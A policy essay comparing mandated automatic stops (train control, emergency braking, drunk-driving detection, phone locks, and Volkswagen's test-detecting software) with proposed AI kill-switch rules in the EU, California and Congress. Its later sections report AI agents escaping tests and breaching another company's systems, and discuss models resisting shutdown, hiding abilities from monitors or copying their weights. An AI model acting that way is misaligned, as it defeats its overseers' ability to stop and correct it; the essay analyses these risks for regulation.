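The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. A scan had found no faults in the vehicles, and the researchers had checked the portable instruments against laboratory ones. A cold engine couldn't explain the gap, because the road tests began with warm engines while the laboratory cycle included a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. Vehicle C also showed that a diesel could stay within the limit in most of the same driving.

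Thompson and colleagues didn't identify the software, and they warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles from a sample of three.

The official test had missed the gap because the software turned the controls on whenever a car was being tested. Running the test more often, or on more cars, would have produced more passes. The EPA and California also relied on manufacturers to describe the devices in their cars, and Volkswagen did not disclose this software. After the study appeared in spring 2014, California's regulator asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested its cars again. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed the gap on innocent technical problems.

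### Did testing on the road help?

The 1998 settlements had helped to produce the equipment for testing cars on the road. *Measurement of In-Use, On-Board Emissions from Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2001) describes a portable system that West Virginia University developed under the settlements. Slides by West Virginia University (2002) list the later phases of that work, in which researchers would design test routes, measure trucks already in service and monitor compliance on the road. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) also attributes the American in-use standards for heavy diesel engines to the settlements. But regulators still tested cars mainly on rollers, so Volkswagen could sell its diesels for years without an official road test.

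After Volkswagen's cheating became public in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would routinely screen cars for defeat devices. Volkswagen had to test its own vehicles with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

European officials had begun drafting road tests before the scandal, and a working group was preparing them by 2014. ICCT (2014) had gathered measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in September 2017. At first it let these cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later reduced that allowance to about 1.5 times. Engineers can't easily tune a car to a test that varies with traffic, weather and hills, but this variation also makes results less repeatable, which is one reason for the allowance.

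Later measurements of American trucks show that emissions fell overall, but some trucks still far exceeded the standard. Haugen, Bishop and colleagues measured exhaust at a weigh station near Anaheim, California, and found that heavy trucks emitted 55% less nitrogen oxide per unit of fuel in 2017 than in 2008. Johnson, Scora and colleagues used sensors on 72 heavy diesels in California and found large differences between emissions in use and at certification. Twelve of the trucks emitted more than three times the standard. Road testing does not account for all of the improvement, because emission limits also tightened and new trucks replaced old ones over the same period.

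The accusations continued after the 1998 settlements. In December 2023, Cummins, one of the seven companies, agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in hundreds of thousands of Ram pickup trucks. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins Agrees to Pay Record-Setting Emissions Penalty* (2023).

### Plans that nobody has tried

A chemical plant may run for decades without an explosion, so an inspector can't measure its safety by counting explosions. Governments often respond by telling firms to write and follow their own safety plans. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) is named for this approach. It suits industries where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for regulators to prescribe one device for all of them. A firm knows its own plant better than any official does, which also helps it write a convincing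 plan it doesn't intend to follow.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators must intervene at several stages of production and that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe a government that tells firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge how well they do it. An agency doesn't use that power if it only checks whether a plan exists.

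The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear much of what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that many employers created equal-opportunity offices and written policies partly to show that they were complying. In such symbolic compliance, the people who write a policy may sincerely believe in it while managers go on hiring and promoting as before. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted these policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped to decide what counted as obeying the law.

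Regulators approved BP's 2009 plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife. BP also stated that it and its contractors could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. When a BP well blew out in 2010, it released around 60,000 barrels a day at first, and skimming vessels recovered about 3% of the total. Some critics fear that AI stop rules will create a similar false baseline, an official minimum that reassures people without protecting them.

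Planning requirements can still reduce harm. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) compared factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in states that did not. Reported releases of toxic chemicals fell more where plans were required, although the effect faded after several years. Massachusetts required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out, so the benefit probably came from managers noticing waste that was cheap to avoid. The factories reported their own releases, so the evidence is weaker than an inspector's measurements would be.

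American meat plants have to identify the steps where contamination could enter, set limits for those steps and record whether they stay within them. When the Department of Agriculture introduced this requirement in 1996, it also began testing meat for salmonella, so inspectors could compare a plant's records with their own test results.

Researchers have studied only some of these rules closely. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that research had lagged behind the use of such rules. The existing evidence supports requiring plans when firms can still find cheap improvements, but gives less reason to trust a plan for a rare emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

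### Telling paper compliance from an honest shortfall

Products often do worse in use than in tests, even when nobody cheats. In those cases, the gap usually grows as conditions get harder. Vehicle C exceeded the limit on the mountain road, where its engine had to work hardest, but Vehicle A exceeded it by a factor of at least 15 on every route. A large gap in easy conditions is therefore suspicious, especially if it appears as soon as the test ends, though this doesn't prove cheating. A product rigged to pass the test can also do well in some ordinary conditions. Vehicle B, for example, stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway at a steady speed.

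Disclosure is better evidence, because a company that tells the regulator how its product behaves outside the test, and why, lets the regulator object before the product goes on sale. This is why it mattered whether the EPA had known about the truck engines. How a company responds when someone finds a gap also matters. An honest explanation should lead to a repair that an independent tester can confirm, whereas Volkswagen's update made its cars better at detecting tests.

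An inspector can ask when the company last carried out a written procedure, who chose the conditions and what went wrong. A company that has seriously practiced under difficult conditions will probably have records of a few failures and of the changes it made afterwards. If its file holds only policies, signatures and successful drills, the procedure may work very well, or the company may have practiced only the easy cases. The inspector can find out which by choosing the conditions of the next drill without announcing them in advance.

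## What have mandates for automatic stopping achieved?

Since 2008, American lawmakers have required four kinds of automatic stop. Railroads finished installing a system that brakes trains, but five years late. Most new cars have automatic emergency brakes, but the government has proposed giving carmakers until 2031 to meet a stricter standard. There is still no standard for technology that stops drunk people from driving. Phone makers easily complied with laws requiring a lock for stolen phones, because the largest had already built one.

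### Positive train control

In September 2008 the driver of a commuter train in Los Angeles, who had been texting, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress passed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain highly toxic chemicals. PTC is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position (METRO Magazine, *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads*, 2020).

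In the most common design, a computer in the locomotive holds a map of the track, including its slopes and speed limits, and uses satellite signals to find the train's position. Devices beside the track report by radio how the signals and switches are set. The railroad's central servers send temporary speed limits and the point up to which the train may travel. The computer continually calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed, its weight and the slope. If the train gets too close to a stopping point, the computer warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, it applies the brakes. A loaded freight train can need more than a mile to stop, so the computer often has to act before the driver can see the danger.

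Parts of this technology existed in 2008. Amtrak was using one version on its busiest route, and the freight railroad BNSF was testing another. But American trains often run on other companies' tracks, and no system worked across the whole network. The law therefore forced railroads to turn prototypes into a shared national system.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published its detailed requirements in January 2010, which left the railroads just under six years to comply. GAO's *Positive Train Control*, a 2013 report by Congress's auditors, found that almost all the railroads were adding PTC to their existing signals but were struggling to meet the deadline. The railroads also needed thousands of radio antennas, but in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission made them stop putting these up until it had decided how to review the effects on historic and tribal sites.

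In autumn 2015 several large railroads told Congress that they would soon stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals such as chlorine, because running those trains without PTC after the deadline would be illegal. Many commuter trains use freight tracks, and water companies need chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Justice Powell had doubted that anyone would cut off electricity in St. Louis to enforce a clean-air rule. The railroads used the same doubt about enforcement to their advantage by saying they would stop these services themselves.

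In October, Congress relented and passed a law that, according to the Department of Transportation, moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that met six criteria. These included having installed all the equipment and obtained the radio frequencies, so a railroad could no longer get more time just because it was late.

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The 41 railroads covered by the law had also made their systems work together, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. The delay had probably led to deaths. In December 2017, before the railroad had switched on PTC at a 30-mile-per-hour curve in Washington State, an Amtrak train entered the curve at nearly 80 and three people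 died.

PTC was also very expensive. The FRA expected it to cost $9.55 billion over 20 years and produce $440 million in safety benefits, or almost $22 of cost for every dollar of safety benefit, according to the locomotive drivers' union BLET. A study promoted by the railroads' trade association put the business benefits, such as more efficient operations, at no more than $413 million. Even with these included, costs would be about 11 times the benefits. According to a report commissioned by the Chlorine Institute, which represents chemical shippers, the FRA had vastly understated the benefits (Progressive Railroading, 2010). Both groups had a stake in the estimates because they disagreed about who should pay. The estimates also depend heavily on how often one expects a disaster, such as a chlorine leak in a city.

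According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012), the agency supported positive train control (PTC) but had for years advised against mandating it immediately. Ellig, an economist at George Mason University, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in Congress's hearings and committee reports on the law. PTC shows that a mandate can produce a working automatic stop across an industry, but by the government's own figures, this mandate's costs exceeded its benefits.

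### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. Shepardson (2025), in *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, reports that 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to make it standard on nearly all their American vehicles by 2022. By late 2023, all 20 had installed it on at least 95% of those vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, estimates that the technology halves rear-end crashes and cuts pedestrian crashes by about a quarter.

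Carmakers achieved this without a mandate, but their promise covered only speeds up to 25 miles per hour, and most deaths happen at higher speeds. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, issued in May 2024, set a much stricter requirement, Standard 127. From September 2029, new cars would have to brake automatically for other vehicles at speeds up to 90 miles per hour and for pedestrians at speeds up to 45.

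NHTSA would check this on a test track at lower speeds. A car must avoid touching a dummy car that is stopped, moving slowly or braking hard. These tests go up to 50 miles per hour if the driver does nothing and 62 if the driver brakes too gently. The car must also avoid a pedestrian dummy at up to 40 miles per hour, in daylight and in the dark. Any contact counts as a failure, and the carmaker can't request a retest.

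In 2023 NHTSA ran versions of these tests on six new vehicle models. The table shows how the vehicles performed against the dummy car in daylight when the driver did nothing.

| Model | Dummy car standing still | Dummy car moving slowly | Dummy car braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | No contact | No contact | Hit it in 3 of 5 trials at 50 mph |
| BMW iX | Hit it in 4 of 15 trials at 25 mph or less and at 31 mph | No contact | No contact |
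| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Hit it at 37 mph | No contact | Hit it at 31 and 50 mph |
| Mazda CX-90 | Hit it at 43 mph | Hit it in 1 of 5 trials at 50 mph | Hit it at 50 mph |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | Hit it at 37 mph | Hit it at 50 mph | Hit it at 50 mph |
| Nissan Pathfinder | Hit it at 37 mph | Hit it at 43 mph | Hit it at 31 and 50 mph |

None of the six avoided the dummy car in every trial. The Toyota came closest, hitting it three times at about 3 miles per hour or less. The BMW stopped in time in eleven trials but hit the stationary dummy car at almost full speed in the other four. Only the Toyota avoided the pedestrian dummy at every speed tested. The insurers' institute, which bases its ratings on both carmakers' data and its own tests, found that 17% of the 2023 systems it rated in daylight always avoided a pedestrian dummy, as did 11% of those it rated at night.

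NHTSA cited the 1972 Chrysler case as authority to require more than existing cars could do. It also argued that the standard was practicable because one model had met each requirement for stopping behind another car at least once. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a car must pass every time. A car that avoids contact in 99% of trials has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50.

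Carmakers objected that to avoid all contact, a car has to brake earlier, when its sensors are less certain of what is ahead, so it will brake unnecessarily more often. They wanted NHTSA to allow gentle impacts at higher travel speeds, as a United Nations regulation does. NHTSA replied that well-designed systems would not brake unnecessarily. The carmakers' argument was reasonable for contact with other cars, since a bump at 3 miles per hour rarely hurts anyone, but the case for allowing contact with pedestrians is much weaker.

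Standard 127 includes two tests for false braking. In one, a car drives over a steel plate on the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake sharply on its own in either test. NHTSA concedes that these tests are "by no means comprehensive", and one industry group warned that a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular test. NHTSA banned dedicated off switches except in police vehicles, so drivers annoyed by false braking can't easily turn the system off. Many drivers would have liked to turn off the seat-belt interlock.

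If NHTSA's estimates are right, Standard 127 is far more cost-effective than PTC. It would cost $354 million a year, mostly for software, and prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries. At the discount rate the FRA used in its estimate for PTC, each dollar spent would bring more than $17 of benefits.

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the industry's challenge to the rule. In June 2024, carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider it, and the agency made only small changes. Their trade association sued in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and ordered a review of recent rules. The court soon put the case on hold, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

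On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes this as an extension, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the current deadline could leave carmakers with vehicles they cannot legally sell. NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light in the agency's tests.

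Those results don't show whether the task is too hard or carmakers have been waiting. Companies design cars years before selling them, so many 2025 models probably took shape before the standard was final. Since early 2025, carmakers have also had good reason to expect a delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group finds the delay especially confusing because the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

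### Impaired-driving prevention

In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit. The 2021 infrastructure law required NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that would prevent or limit impaired driving. The technology could monitor how someone drives, measure their blood alcohol, or both. It has to work passively, which NHTSA interprets as requiring no action from the driver. The devices that courts already order for some convicted drunk drivers aren't passive, because the driver has to blow into them before the car will start.

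The law required a final rule by 15 November 2024 and allowed up to three more years if NHTSA couldn't write one that met the usual legal tests for safety standards. NHTSA missed the date. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), its February report to Congress, says that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The government and carmakers have been developing breath and touch sensors together since 2008, but the sensors are not ready for sale. Cameras that monitor a driver's eyes and face are more common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness or distraction.

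The number of car trips makes even rare mistakes a serious problem. Americans take about 227 billion a year. Suppose every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time, for both sober and drunk drivers. It would wrongly stop about

227,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 227,000,000

trips a year, or more than 600,000 a day. NHTSA gives a lower estimate of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at the same accuracy, without showing how it got there.

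A detector that is 99.9% accurate would stop mostly sober drivers, because sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones. The government estimates that Americans drove drunk about 127 million times in 2020. If each of those was one trip, the detector would catch nearly all of them, but almost two in three of its stops would be mistakes. To keep false stops below a million a year, a detector could wrongly stop no more than one sober trip in about 227,000. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to even 99.9% accuracy.

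The real errors would also be spread unevenly. If a sensor misread people with a certain illness or an unusual way of driving, it might stop the same sober people repeatedly. Some of them would be trying to reach a hospital or escape danger.

Stopping a moving car is harder still, because a car that halts in its lane may cause a crash. NHTSA is therefore studying other responses, such as a warning light. The agency also has no finished test. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with these sensors to try it on. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly stops fewer than one sober trip in 227,000, testers would need about 680,000 sober trips without a false stop.

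In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against defunding the mandate, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026). Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, pressed NHTSA to act. But the agency's February report gave no date for even a proposed rule.

The 2021 law set a deadline for NHTSA but none for carmakers, who don't have to build a detector until NHTSA writes a standard. A carmaker that builds a good one might even bring the mandate closer, as with the smart gun in New Jersey. The insurers' institute plans to make features that address risky driving part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, which may give carmakers a better reason to develop them.

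### Phone kill switches

Minnesota and California passed laws in 2014 against phone theft, which had become one of the most common kinds of street robbery. Both applied to smartphones made from July 2015 onward. Minnesota required each phone to have an anti-theft tool or be able to download one. California required a lock that would make a stolen phone useless even after a thief erased it. California also required the phone to prompt its owner to turn on the lock during setup, which in practice made the lock the default.

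Apple had already introduced such a lock in September 2013, and Samsung had one on some phones before either law passed. In April 2014 the main phone makers and networks promised to offer anti-theft tools on new phones from July 2015. The laws mostly codified what Apple was already doing, and were technology-based for companies that had no lock. They mainly spread the lock to cheaper phones and to people who would never have looked for it in a menu.

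In the year after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to officials who had campaigned for kill switches. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that the number of phones stolen in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014.

These figures are decent evidence that locks deter thieves, but not that the laws did, because the falls came before July 2015. The campaign for the laws may still have helped, since prosecutors were publicly pressing Apple and Samsung to act before Apple released its lock. Later figures don't settle the question either, because phone makers sold much the same phones in every state, so researchers can't compare states that had a law with states that didn't.

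The benefit may also not last. Phone theft in London rose again in the 2020s, when nearly every smartphone had a lock. Thieves learned to sell stolen phones for parts, ship them abroad or trick the owners into unlocking them. A stop may need regular improvement to keep working as thieves adapt, but a law that requires only a lock gives companies little reason to improve it.

### Comparing the four

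| Mandate | Technology when the law passed | Need for shared standards | Cost of a wrong stop | Quality of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Working on some lines | Very high | Delay | Good, on real track |
| Emergency braking | Common, but not at the required level | Low | Possible crash from behind | Good for missed stops, weak for false ones |
| Impaired driving | Not available | Low | Sober driver stranded or stopped in traffic | Not yet developed |
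| Phone locks | On sale from the largest makers | Low | Owner locked out until they prove who they are | Simple |

The readiness of the technology explains much of the difference. Phone makers had almost nothing to invent, while no company had a passive alcohol detector ready to sell. But readiness doesn't explain why railroads completed a difficult system while carmakers may get two more years for what NHTSA expected to be mostly a software upgrade. Congress set the railroads' deadline, so only Congress could move it, and each extension came with a new date. NHTSA set the braking deadline and can change it, as it repeatedly did with airbags.

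Shared standards made positive train control (PTC) slower and more expensive to deploy. A railroad's PTC was of little use to a visiting train whose equipment couldn't communicate with it, so railroads had to coordinate in a way that carmakers don't when they improve their brakes. One capable company therefore couldn't show that the whole industry was ready, and the slowest railroads could hold back the rest. The same could happen with AI systems if stopping one requires several companies to act together.

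The harm from wrong stops also depends on how often the system must decide whether to stop. A phone lock usually acts only when the owner reports a theft or someone tries to erase the phone. An alcohol detector tests the driver on every trip, so it needs to be far more accurate for people to tolerate it. The same would be true of an automatic stop for a widely used AI system if it checked billions of requests.

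Missed stops are much easier to test for than false ones. An inspector can put a dummy in front of a car and see whether it brakes, but cannot test every harmless shadow, sign or bridge that might make it brake for no reason. Land Line reports that federal investigators have been looking into false braking in Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

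## What do AI stop rules require?

Lawmakers and officials have drafted four main rules that would require someone to be able to stop an AI system. None was binding in early December 2026. The European Union has enacted one but postponed it, and California's governor vetoed another in 2024. The third is a bill in a committee of the US House of Representatives, and the fourth is a set of recommendations that California published in November.

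Whether a stop rule forces new technology depends on what companies can already do. A company that runs its model on its own or rented servers can switch off those servers, close customers' accounts and limit how many requests the model answers. A rule that requires only these steps codifies existing capabilities.

### A stop button in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run a water supply. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14(4)(e), those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

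For a program that ranks job applicants, the duty is codifying, because an employer can close the program and read the applications. Reaching a "safe state" takes more when the system controls something physical. If an AI system is adjusting valves at a waterworks, stopping it may leave half of them open, so the provider has to decide beforehand what the valves will do. Engineers have long designed such fallbacks for industrial machinery, so the duty is technology-based at most. It could be forcing for an AI agent that is partway through many linked tasks, if nobody knows how to leave them all in a safe condition. But Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that it can do less in a hard case.

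The article sets no maximum stopping time or failure rate. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, but the provider chooses the metrics. For most of the listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

An employer who presses the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act stops only its own system, and the same software keeps running at other companies. Article 14 doesn't require the developer of the underlying model to be able to halt it everywhere. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models don't include a stop button either, although the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

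The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. NHTSA had a similar problem with airbags, when a court made it write a better specification for its crash-test dummy before its airbag rule could take effect. A provider that breaches the duty will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

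### California's vetoed bill

*SB 1047*, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to build in the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a model that would need more than $100 million of computing. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions of it, as long as the developer controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut off the machines a customer was using to train or run models.

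This duty was broader than Europe's because it covered training and began before there was any product to sell. It still codified what companies could already do, since a developer can end its own training run and a cloud company can cut off a customer. The bill didn't define "promptly", and the duty didn't cover copies outside the developer's control.

The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2026, to assess their compliance. They would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would order a shutdown. An auditor could have discovered that a company had no shutdown capability, but the bill didn't expressly require anyone to rehearse a shutdown.

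Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach*, he warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was worried that the bill would miss dangerous smaller models, not that stops might fail.

In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that required transparency rather than regulatory control. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks and, as a California Assembly committee analysis notes, comply with it. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability, so it can hold a company to a shutdown procedure only if the company has chosen to include one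 in its framework.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act demands

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The text they published would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue binding rules. The rules would require covered companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

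Requirements to stop inference or end access are codifying for any company that serves its model from machines it controls. A requirement to suspend an account is also codifying, since companies already do this when a customer breaks their terms. A requirement to suspend a pattern of use is probably technology-based. If attackers spread their requests over hundreds of accounts, the company has to recognize that the requests belong together before it can block them, and some companies will be better at this than others.

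Shutting down is harder to classify because the bill doesn't define it. Since the bill already lists stopping inference separately, a court might assume that "shut down" means something more, such as also ending training. If it meant disabling every copy of a model, including stolen ones, the duty would be technology-forcing, because a company can't switch off computers that belong to someone else. But the bill mentions no such duty, and companies would have good reason to prefer a reading that is easier to comply with.

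The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle (slow down) their systems. The bill itself includes throttling only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary "shall consider". The same list includes disabling a single ability and moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would make a stop less disruptive, and some would be much harder than a full shutdown, but the Secretary could consider them and decide not to require them.

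### No number to meet

The Kill Switch Act sets no numerical requirement like the stopping distance in NHTSA's truck-brake standard. A company that needs six hours to stop its AI system, or whose stop works nine times out of ten, could still claim to have the technical capability to stop it. The bill therefore isn't a performance standard, and since it prescribes no device, it isn't a design standard either.

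It addresses speed only in emergencies. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then "as soon as practicable" preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order.

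Once the company confirms that it has complied, the Secretary must check through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The bill lets the department investigate earlier by subpoenaing documents and testimony but doesn't require it to, so the first official test of a company's stop could take place during an emergency. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders couldn't use it to compare companies' stops.

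The bill also excuses a minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible when a company finds the fault by testing its stop, because fear of fines might otherwise discourage testing. But since the 30 days start only at discovery, a company that never tests could learn during a real incident that its stop doesn't work, repair it within a month and argue that it had broken no rule. The excuse would be safer if it applied only to defects that a company found in its own drills.

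### Which companies and incidents count

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or builds it into another, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A laboratory that develops a very powerful model and sells nothing would therefore be exempt. The bill is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a newer one to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. But the definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost, so the Secretary could argue that a company whose products bring it under the Act must be able to stop its unreleased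 models too.

The revenue test is also ambiguous. If it applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt until the year after it had earned $500 million, and by then the company might have replaced it. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's covered systems together, because counting each model separately would defeat the purpose of the Act. Stating this in the bill would easily settle the matter.

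Covered incidents include interference with an instruction to shut down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The drafters plainly foresaw that a system might resist being stopped, but they didn't specify in the bill that the required capability must work against one that does.

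Incidents count only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so it might not have counted. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent has arguably left that environment once it breaks into another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that its test was still running.

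### Could the yearly rules get stricter?

The Secretary would have to reissue the rules every year and update the definitions of covered companies and systems, so a weak first rule could be strengthened later. The first rule could require only what companies already do, and later rules could require a halt within ten minutes, then within one minute, with a drill to prove it. Announcing the stricter limits in advance would make the rule technology-forcing instead of just codifying existing practice.

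The bill gives some support for this. The Secretary must consider measures matched to the severity and immediacy of a risk, which is hard to do without asking how fast a measure works. Defining what counts as a technical capability could also include deciding how quickly and reliably a stop must work.

But companies would have good arguments against a stated halting time. The bill fixes the list of required actions. It also gives the Secretary 180 days to publish "voluntary standards" for shutting down AI systems, and a company could say that Congress would not have called them voluntary if it had wanted binding numbers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. I think an agency would have a fair chance of defending a halting time, but it should expect a lawsuit.

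The bill doesn't require the Secretary to tighten the rule, whereas the fuel economy law requires NHTSA to set standards at the "maximum feasible" level. A Secretary who disliked the Act could issue much the same rule each year. If a Secretary who supported it tried to tighten the rule, the ratchet effect would discourage companies from demonstrating a very fast stop, since doing so could lead to a stricter requirement.

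The first rule would almost certainly codify existing practice. Ninety days is very little time to write a technical standard. The Federal Railroad Administration took about 15 months to turn the law on positive train control into detailed requirements, and NHTSA missed its three-year deadline for impaired-driving technology. An agency with only 90 days would probably copy what the companies say they already do. The voluntary standards wouldn't be due until three months after the binding rule. Like the impaired-driving law, the bill sets a deadline for the government to write its rule but none for companies to comply, so the compliance date would depend on the rule.

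On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when any unpassed bill expires. He would be well placed to reintroduce it, since Democrats will control the House next year and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors.

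### California tries again

By September 2026 Newsom had changed his mind about kill switches. After AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require kill switches. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with help from the emergency services office and four outside experts.

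The recommendations distinguish a company's ability to stop its systems from the state's power to order a stop. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. CalMatters describes this as a requirement to show that they can shut down models in an emergency, so a written plan alone would not be enough.

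According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a protocol would require the company to work with its cloud providers and be able to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test these procedures periodically.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would also have to look for ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist, it might copy its weights to another computer, or outsiders might get hold of the shutdown controls. Duties to halt training and restrict access codify what companies can already do. A duty to show that a shutdown would work against a model trying to prevent it comes much closer to technology-forcing, because a company would need evidence about behavior that may never have appeared in its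 tests. How far the rule forces new technology therefore depends largely on whether companies must prevent these failures or only investigate them.

The demonstration's reliability would depend on the people checking it. The state would license independent verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise. These organizations would test companies throughout training and deployment and give the state their unredacted findings. If a company couldn't prove that it met the standards, a court could forbid further development until it did, much as the EPA can keep an uncertified car off the market.

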